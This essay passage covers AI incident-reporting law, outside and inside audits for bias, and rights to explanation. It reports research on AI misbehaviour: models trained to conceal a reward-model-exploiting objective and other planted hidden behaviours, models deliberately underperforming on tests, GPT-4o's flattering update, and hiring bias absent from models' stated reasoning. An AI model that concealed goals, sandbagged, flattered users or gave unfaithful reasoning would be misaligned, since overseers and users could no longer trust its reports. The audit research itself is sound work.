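Both investigations relied on evidence that a company had chosen to keep. Lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to make parts of this mandatory, though they have gone further with reporting than with preserving evidence.

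Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and to investigate. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring.

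Under a separate duty in the Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, commits companies to reporting the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. A provider with poor logs can reconstruct very little, so under the draft's wording it would have little to report.

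California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. SB 53 has no general requirement to keep the activity logs that somebody could later use to check that description.

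### What an investigator cannot do without

Investigators need a record before they can properly begin, and their job is to produce an explanation from it. In Tempe, they did this with a log and a description of the software. The investigation might have gone a little deeper if a regulator had required Uber to use a model whose every classification a person could understand, but the board reached a useful conclusion without that.

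Other evidence can sometimes stand in for part of a record. The warehouse investigators learned most of what they knew about the scuffle from witnesses, and a developer can rerun a model to see whether it repeats a failure. But rerunning it requires records of the version, settings and inputs from that day. What an adequate record contains also depends on the machine. Twelve numbers a second were nearly enough for a powered suit. The record for a self-driving car must include its classifications and the design documents that explain what they mean, and the record for an agent must include its chain of thought as well. To learn why an agent was disposed to misbehave, investigators would also need the training data and the history of changes to the model, which behavioural logs of the kind Winfield and Jirotka proposed do not contain.

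Investigators need attribution for some findings but not others. They can establish how a suit or a car failed without knowing who made which decision, but they cannot find organisational causes that way. A report without those causes would not have addressed Uber's safety culture. Investigators do not need a verdict on fault, and the NTSB deliberately avoids giving one.

METR and the NTSB both worked from material that a company had shared with them, and published their conclusions afterwards. The public didn't need to see the evidence, but the records had to exist and competent people had to have access to them, and a law can require both.

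## Can bias and malfunction be diagnosed from outside the system?

Bias is harder to notice than a crash like the one in Tempe, because no single refused loan reveals it. Noticing that a system treats two groups differently is separate from finding out why, and neither settles whether the difference is unfair. People who argue that nobody can diagnose bias without transparency usually mean all three tasks, but an outsider can do some of them far more easily than others.

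### Counting the errors

Two well-known studies from the 2010s show how much an outsider can detect. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The vendors said little about their methods and nothing about their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs to a system and see its outputs.

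Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86 per cent of another, so a service could do badly on everyone else and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru added a better set of inputs by collecting official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The error rates were as follows.

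| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South Africans alone, whose photographs were good across skin types. The pattern held, and the only people Microsoft's service misclassified in that subset were darker-skinned women.

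The other study examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how ProPublica's journalists studied the program without running it. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched these with court and jail records by name and date of birth, and looked at who had been arrested for a new offence within two years.

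Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

ProPublica had less than black-box access to COMPAS in one way, because it could not choose the inputs. But it knew what happened to defendants afterwards, which it could not have learned by querying the software. Buolamwini and Gebru could check each answer immediately, while a prediction about a defendant can't be checked until two years have passed. An auditor of COMPAS therefore needs records of outcomes much more than she needs to run the software.

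Those records can mislead. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches and found that about 4 per cent were wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious mistake. Among people with less than two years of data, the journalists had correctly dropped those with no new arrest but wrongly kept those who had been rearrested. This inflated the share of reoffenders but did not affect the 45 and 23 per cent figures, which describe only people with no new arrest. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, which few auditors do.

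Bias is also hard to diagnose in small groups. Suppose the bank refuses 30 per cent of applicants regardless of who they are. It will still refuse at least 45 per cent of a group of 20 about one time in nine. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that auditors who compare such rates with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. He proposed statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and allow an auditor to conclude that there is too little data to tell. Access to the model's internals would not solve this problem, because the group would still have too few people.

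### From a gap to its cause

Neither study established why the gaps existed. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected the training data but couldn't see it, and they acknowledged that skin colour itself might not be the cause. Darker skin may be associated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the photographs the vendors had used. COMPAS drew on 137 questions, and its maker, Northpointe, told ProPublica that the formula considered factors such as education and employment. Northpointe kept the calculations secret, so outsiders could not tell which answers caused the disparity.

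*Saving Face* (2020) retested face analysis services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, which the companies had updated after public audits of how well they classified gender. On that task, the gap between the best and worst group was now 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, compared with 19.1 for a third company, Clarifai. But the paper still found large gaps on other tasks. Plausibly, the two companies fixed what the auditors had measured and left the underlying cause in place, although an outside test can't confirm that.

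In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) identified a cause of bias in a commercial program that American health systems used to pick out patients for extra care. At one large hospital, they had the program's input data, the score it gave each patient, and the patient's later illnesses and costs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the program did not use race.

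They also knew that the program's makers had designed it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, so they could check the scores against costs as well as illness. The program did well on costs, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how much help Black patients needed.

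Obermeyer and colleagues simulated what would have happened if patients with the same score had been equally sick, and found that the share of Black patients among those the program selected automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained their own versions of the program. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the program was trained to predict cost, and 26.7 per cent Black when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. This second comparison, in which the share nearly doubles, is the better guide to what changing the program's target would have achieved.

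They did all this with a large set of records and one fact about the program's design. They didn't study its inner workings, which probably wouldn't have helped much. Anyone who traced every calculation would have found a competent predictor of medical costs. The mistake was the decision to use cost as a stand-in for need, and even a very short formula could have contained the same mistake.

The same goes for some malfunctions. An auditor with the bank's decisions could see that refusals jumped the morning after the update and guess that the update was to blame. She could then find the muddled incomes in the log. She wouldn't need to understand the scoring model, because it was working correctly on the wrong numbers.

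### Equal in which respect?

Northpointe's defenders replied to ProPublica that a high COMPAS score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants. A rating of medium or high risk was correct 63 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 59 per cent of the time for white defendants. ProPublica had published these figures itself, so the two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about which of them showed whether COMPAS was fair.

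A simplified example shows why both sides could be right about the numbers. There are two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. These shares are the groups' base rates. A program flags some of these people as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
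| Share of reoffenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders flagged) | 20% | 5% |

The program flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of reoffenders caught and *r* the share of flags that are correct, then the false positive rate is

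*c* × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *b*/(1 − *b*).

The first two terms together give the number of mistaken flags per reoffender, and the last converts that into a rate among non-reoffenders. If *c* and *r* are the same for both groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the program makes no mistaken flags or catches no reoffenders. If the false positive rates were instead equal, at 20 per cent, and the program still caught 80 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, group B would have 160 mistaken flags and 160 correct ones. A flag would then be right 80 per cent of the time in group A and 50 per cent of the time in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would misjudge group B.

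In Broward County the base rates did differ. On ProPublica's figures, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested within two years, though both figures are probably too high, given Barenstein's finding. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which further widened the gap in false positives.

Which equality matters more depends on what a flag does to people. If it keeps someone in jail, there is a strong case for caring most about people who are wrongly flagged. If it offers them extra medical care, a mistaken flag does little harm, but missing someone who needs the care does a lot. Publishing the source code, or letting an auditor read every weight in the model, would not change the figures in the table or give a reason to prefer one row to another.

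It wouldn't show whether the base rates were accurate, either. ProPublica counted arrests, since it had no record of crimes that went undetected. Researchers would have to study the police to find out whether they are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct. If they are, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing and carries over into the program.

Some people reasonably object that discrimination is about how a decision is made, whatever its results. On their view, a bank that marks women down is acting unfairly even if it also marks them up for something else and approves equal shares of men and women, so outcomes alone would not reveal the unfairness. Ferrara's thesis includes a test for such cases, which breaks each decision down into the contributions of the different inputs and checks whether a second program can guess a person's group from the breakdown. If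 it can, the inputs are contributing differently to decisions about different groups. An auditor with this conception of fairness needs some access to how the system decides, or an accurate approximation of it, but she has to choose that conception before she can know what to look for.

### A bias that the reasoning did not mention

Older scoring programs produce numbers, but language models can also write out their reasoning, which seems to make them much easier to check for prejudice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on hiring. They gave models the same résumés under different names, chosen to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. They also told the models not to discriminate.

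The models showed almost no bias in the simple version of this test, which earlier researchers had used. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates now reached 12 per cent. Adding a description of Meta raised the bias of one open model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 to 11 per cent. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

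Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 per cent in one setting. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when only the name's demographic signal changed, and its reasoning contained no acknowledgement of this. Comparing outputs, as Buolamwini and Gebru had done, revealed bias that an auditor who asked only for explanations would have missed.

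Access to the models' internals was useful for repair. As a language model processes text, it turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, and used the difference, after some scaling, as a "direction" that tracks race; they did the same for gender. While the model was reading a résumé, they then moved its activations to a neutral point along each direction. If **v** is an activation, **u** the direction (with length 1) and *b* the midpoint between the two groups, the model continues with

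**v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**.

Everything else about the activation stays the same. This brought the gaps below 2.5 per cent in every case, and usually below 1 per cent. It also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. Outsiders can use the method only on open models, because it requires changing activations, which the makers of commercial models don't let them do.

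Karvonen and Marks removed the bias without finding its cause. They suspected the talk of diversity on Meta's careers page, but deleting it left the bias about the same. The repair worked because they knew where in the model the information about race was.

### How much should an auditor see?

These cases bear on a dispute about what access auditors should have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The right-hand column applies them to the bank.

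| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to choose inputs and see outputs | Does changing only the applicant's sex change the decision? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How close was the decision? |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Does the model infer an applicant's sex when the form omits it? |
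| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | What did the developers train the model to predict, and on whose loans? |

The last row is independent of the others, because an auditor could have all the documents and no access to the model, or full access and no documents. Obermeyer and colleagues made their most important discovery with this kind of information.

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests are only as good as the inputs auditors think of, and that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them. No finite number of queries can prove that a failure will never occur, but examining the model's internals may provide evidence that it won't. For example, a model might flatter users by adopting their politics. An auditor could try thousands of conversations, find no flattery and still not know whether she had missed some. She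 would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this if she could show that its internals carry no information about whether a user is conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues suggested protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run tests on the company's servers or work in secure rooms on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit.

The mathematician and algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil disagreed. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she replied that she doesn't have to think of inputs because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how the system treated actual people. She argued that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that engineers should find out where. In her view, an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones. If a system keeps passing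 a good battery of discrimination tests, she doesn't care whether the reasoning underneath is bad.

O'Neil is right that this is enough for detection, and both Gender Shades and the COMPAS study support her. But historical data exist only after a system has made decisions about people, and auditors can use them only if a company or a court hands them over. Before a launch, the auditor has to invent inputs. The hiring study complicates her position, because the same models passed a simple test and failed a realistic one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, but they are faithful only for the inputs the auditor tried. If Karvonen and Marks had stopped at the simple test, their results would have been accurate for that test but would have misled them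 about how the models behave in realistic conditions.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared black-box and white-box tests. In one task, the model had to classify 1,000 real loan applicants as good or bad credit risks from their profiles. For the black-box test, they changed the gender stated in the profile. For the white-box test, they left gender out and pushed the model's activations towards "female" or "male". With Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the black-box test showed a difference of less than 1 per cent, while the white-box test showed a sensitivity of about 5 per cent, to men's disadvantage.

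The gap was larger on a task where models decided whether to convict a speaker from a few words in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal work, comparing dialects showed a difference of about 3 points against Black defendants, while shifting the model's activations showed about 20. Stating the speaker's race gave a difference of almost 15 points in the opposite direction, so two sensible black-box tests indicated bias against different groups.

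The white-box test was more consistent about which way the bias ran, but the size of its result varied too. When Cyberey and colleagues used a different dataset to find the direction for race in the model's activations, the figure fell from 20 points to less than 5. It is also unclear what such a figure means for an actual defendant, since changing activations directly may put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Cyberey and colleagues partly addressed this by writing inputs with stronger implicit clues to gender, and found that the black-box measure then rose towards the white-box one. The internal test had therefore detected something real, which they could also find from outside once they knew what to look for.

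### Looking for something hidden

Auditors know to check for racial and gender bias, but a language model might also have learned an aim that nobody has thought to test for and that it doesn't reveal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find such an aim. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, including exploiting those programs' known mistakes. They also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then tried to discover it.

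Three teams succeeded, using a mixture of prompting, searches of the training data and tools for reading the model's internals. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. That team had neither the training data nor the weights, so the game can't show which of them made the difference, and four teams is a small sample. These limits weaken the result as evidence that auditors need white-box access, which is how people often cite it.

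In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment at a scale that allows comparison. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Instead of human teams, they used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

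With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. They raised the figure to between 52 and 58 per cent. White-box tools helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, but one of them, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall figure to 22.3 per cent. It made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

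Success can depend heavily on which tool the agent uses. Some of the models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent seldom noticed this with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. Another tool made the models write the *user's* side of a conversation, and they invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts.

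This result is surprisingly good for outsiders, but it has limits. Developers had planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, and behaviours that arise on their own may be harder or easier to find. On the most secretive models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also note a 2025 study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The agent often had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, so better investigators might get more out of the same white-box tools.

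*How to train your model organism* (October 2026) reports similarly mixed results for medicine. The study planted biases in 163 clinical models and gave an AI auditor ten answers in which the bias was present. The auditor identified racial biases most often and age biases least often. Adding any of three white-box tools to black-box access helped it find racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias. White-box access is probably worth having, and an auditor with it can also run black-box tests. But these studies give little support to the claim that nobody can detect a hidden bias without it.

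### What OpenAI could not explain

OpenAI had every kind of access to GPT-4o when, on 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made the model more flattering. Users with ordinary chat access and no training in auditing soon noticed the change and posted examples of the model praising bad ideas.

OpenAI had missed the fault before release. According to the account it published a week later, its standard tests had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the update. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so it relied on the favourable results. Although OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the records of every change, it hadn't looked for the flattery that its customers found in a few days.

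Knowing about the fault did not make its cause obvious. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. It mainly suspected a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which may have weakened another signal that had been keeping flattery in check. This hypothesis is sensible, since people tend to approve of compliments. But inspecting several changes one at a time can't confirm their joint effect. Even three changes can be kept or dropped in eight combinations, and a thorough test would mean training and testing a model for each.

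On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version without waiting for an answer. To do that, it only needed to know which version to restore.

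## Does transparency protect privacy and autonomy or threaten them?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model without knowing what had gone wrong, because it controlled the model. A person refused a loan by a bank has no control over the bank's system, so what she can do next depends largely on what the bank tells her. Several philosophers have argued for this reason that people need explanations to protect their autonomy, meaning their ability to run their own lives. But explanations and logs can also reveal information about other people that they may well want kept private.

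### Deciding what to delegate

In medical ethics, autonomy is a patient's right to make decisions about her own treatment. Floridi and colleagues adapted this idea for AI4People because people who use AI willingly hand over some of their decisions. They argued that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take a decision back, as a pilot does by switching off the autopilot. They called this "meta-autonomy". People can't exercise it sensibly without some idea of how the system would act in their place.

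A track record can show how reliable a system is without any explanation of its answers, but it describes only average performance, and people often need to know about one case. If a diagnostic system is right 95 times in 100, a doctor who sees only its answers can't tell which ones are wrong. An explanation could help her if it showed that the system had relied on a smudge on the scan, though a reliable confidence score might help just as much.

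The argument also does little for the refused applicant, since the bank decided to delegate without asking her. Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that explanations support the autonomy of people who make decisions with an algorithm, while the people affected by those decisions need explanations to know whether their trust is warranted. For Cheon, the duty to explain can give way to other duties, such as accuracy in medical diagnosis or speed in an emergency.

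### Knowing the rules

Another version of the autonomy argument starts with the applicant. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) compared people in the applicant's position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of or what rules the court follows. Her first real example is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs because of scores from a complex, proprietary model. Bax asked how anyone could justify evaluating people with a measure that the evaluator couldn't explain.

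Vredenburgh says these people lack "informed self-advocacy". They can't give useful opinions on what the rules should be, plan their lives around the rules, or hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Her argument covers only institutions that have authority over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and, in many societies, lenders. Explanation is a right there only if it protects an important interest, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

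Much of the dispute is about alternatives to explanation. A critic might say that evidence of unfairness is easier to get than an explanation and works as well. For example, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. None explained why, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint based on the test result alone.

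Vredenburgh replied that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people with the same evidence would not have complained, because they would not have known why employers used the test or whether it measured anything relevant. She therefore thinks institutions owe people the rule and the main reasons for it. To help people plan, institutions also owe them an account of what generally causes the outcomes the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan.

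They do not normally owe each person a reconstruction of her own case. Vredenburgh's example is an algorithm that the Australian government used to find people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. The government then sent them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their notices without knowing anything more about how the government had produced them.

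The cost condition raises a dilemma. An accurate explanation of a complicated system may be too complicated to use, and a simple one may be wrong. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this but cost decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules at a high level and giving people free access to experts, as welfare agencies have traditionally given claimants caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ring to find out which form or signature was missing. For high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would forbid systems so opaque that people cannot learn how to satisfy the rules.

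Free experts are a good idea, but they weaken the claim that the applicant herself must have the explanation. If she had an advocate as capable as Behm's father, she would mainly need to know that something might be wrong and whom to call, and the advocate would need the rule and the reasons behind it.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right to an explanation more broadly. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that in most cases the right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or worse than another way to secure the same benefits. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right.

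Cordasco and Véliz objected in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026 that the right would make some decisions worse. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be true and open to checking. They argued that this requirement conflicts with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go, as an employer might when filling a new kind of job. They would base duties to explain on legality, fairness and trust instead. The objection is stronger for hiring than for lending, because a bank can usually write down its criteria in advance.

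### What would have changed the answer

A bank can often give an applicant a useful explanation of its decision without showing her its model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed giving people a *counterfactual explanation*, which tells them how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way.

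Suppose the bank's rule is

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15.

| | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual application | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| With a higher income | 47.5 | 15 | 50 |
| With less debt | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| With some of each | 43 | 12 | 50 |

The bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 47,500 or a debt of 10,000. This gives her two targets without revealing the formula.

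There are many other combinations that would have passed, so somebody has to choose which to mention. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed looking for the one closest to the applicant's actual situation. If *x* is her application, *f* the scoring model and *y*′ the score she needs, a computer searches for an alternative application *x*′ that makes

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

as small as possible. The first term penalises alternatives that miss the target score, and a large λ makes that penalty strict. The second measures how far the alternative is from her real application.

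The answer depends on how the bank measures distance. Measured in thousands, paying off 5 of debt is a smaller change than earning 7.5 more. Wachter and her co-authors suggested dividing each change by how much that quantity typically varies between people. If the typical variation is 10 for income and 5 for debt, the rise in income counts as 0.75 and the cut in debt as 1, so the computer would now tell her to earn more. Both pieces of advice are true, but the programmer who chose the measure also chose which one she hears, and may never have considered whether she could follow it.

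Counterfactuals can also help people contest mistakes. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 should score 75 and get the loan. After the update that confused monthly with annual incomes, the system will record her income as 5, give her a score of −35 and refuse her. When the bank tells her that an income of 47,500 would have been enough, she'll know at once that it has her income wrong, because she earns 60,000.

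Counterfactuals are much less useful for judging whether the rule is fair. Imagine that the bank requires a score of 50 from women and only 35 from men. The first applicant would then have got the loan if she had been a man, but the bank could still give her the same two targets, and both would be correct. She would need to see other people's results, or the rule itself, to find out. A counterfactual may also show her that debt matters more than income, but she can't tell from it whether the bank has a good reason for weighting them that way.

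Vredenburgh wanted explanations to include real-world causes for a related reason. Suppose the applicant pays off 5,000 of her debt with an unrecorded loan from her sister. Her score reaches 50, but she is no more likely to repay the bank. An account of what helps people repay loans would give her better advice and less encouragement to game the system. Even if she saves the money instead, the bank may change its formula before she has enough, and a counterfactual about last spring's decision doesn't oblige it to approve her next spring.

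In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) accepts that naming the factors that made a difference to a decision can partly explain it, and that this can support autonomy. But she doubts that anyone can extract suitable explanations from many opaque systems, particularly explanations that give reasons, and she would judge those systems by their outcomes instead. Counterfactuals are easy to find and understand when a system has two inputs, but when it has two thousand, the closest alternative might involve tiny changes to dozens of them, which nobody could sensibly treat as advice.

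### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European courts have had to decide how much transparency the law requires. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and its information indicated that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

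The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

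The court's reasoning was close to Vredenburgh's. People have a right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, but the judges thought this right could not fully protect people who didn't understand the reasons for the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal one. According to Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a company claiming a trade secret must instead show the information to a court or data protection authority. The court or authority then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

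Companies have some reason to worry, since even a short explanation can reveal a secret. Anyone who knows that the bank's rule is a weighted sum of income and debt can work out the rule from the two targets in the example. Earning 7.5 more has the same effect as owing 5 less, so debt must count one and a half times as much as income, and either target is then enough to calculate the threshold. A competitor would need far more explanations to reconstruct a model with thousands of inputs, but could collect them.

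The GDPR right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

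Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. That postponement is now law, and the rules will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

The postponed sections contain the duties to keep logs and to tell people when a high-risk system has helped to decide about them. So until December 2027, an applicant can demand an explanation under the Act, but the Act doesn't oblige the bank to tell her that it used AI or to keep the records needed to check its explanation. The postponed sections also contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a reluctant bank could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect yet.

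A simpler duty, in Article 50, is clearly in force: companies must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. A separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content took effect on the same day, though systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot lets people decide whether to ask for a human, which is the choice that Floridi and colleagues wanted to protect, even though people learn nothing about how the chatbot works.

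### Finding out and being found out

Privacy depends partly on transparency, because people cannot object to a use of their data that they have never heard of. The CJEU described access to one's own data as necessary for correcting it, having it erased, objecting to its use and claiming compensation. To exercise these rights, people need to know who holds their data and what the holder does with it, but they seldom need to know how a model works.

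The need for such knowledge may be growing. In October 2026 EU member states passed a change to the GDPR. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, says the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Commission's original proposal would have let companies train AI on personal data without consent, provided that people could object, but that right is of little use to people who don't know about the training.

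But checking an explanation can intrude on other people's privacy. In CK's case, an Austrian court appointed an expert to decide what she needed. The expert listed her own data, the formula and the value Dun & Bradstreet had assigned to her for each factor. So that she could verify these, the expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores would presumably belong to other customers, who had not agreed to their use in her dispute. The Austrian court asked whether it could check such data itself without showing them to CK. The CJEU answered, as it did for trade secrets, that a court or authority examines the data first and then decides how much she may see.

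Explanations can also reveal information about the person they concern. Cheon notes that a full explanation of why a system rejected a job applicant might expose sensitive facts about her. A hiring manager who received it could learn about an illness she had kept to herself.

Transparency may also threaten the privacy of the people whose data trained the model. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick tested whether explanations help with *membership inference*, an attack that tries to discover whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on people with HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns that the neighbour has HIV.

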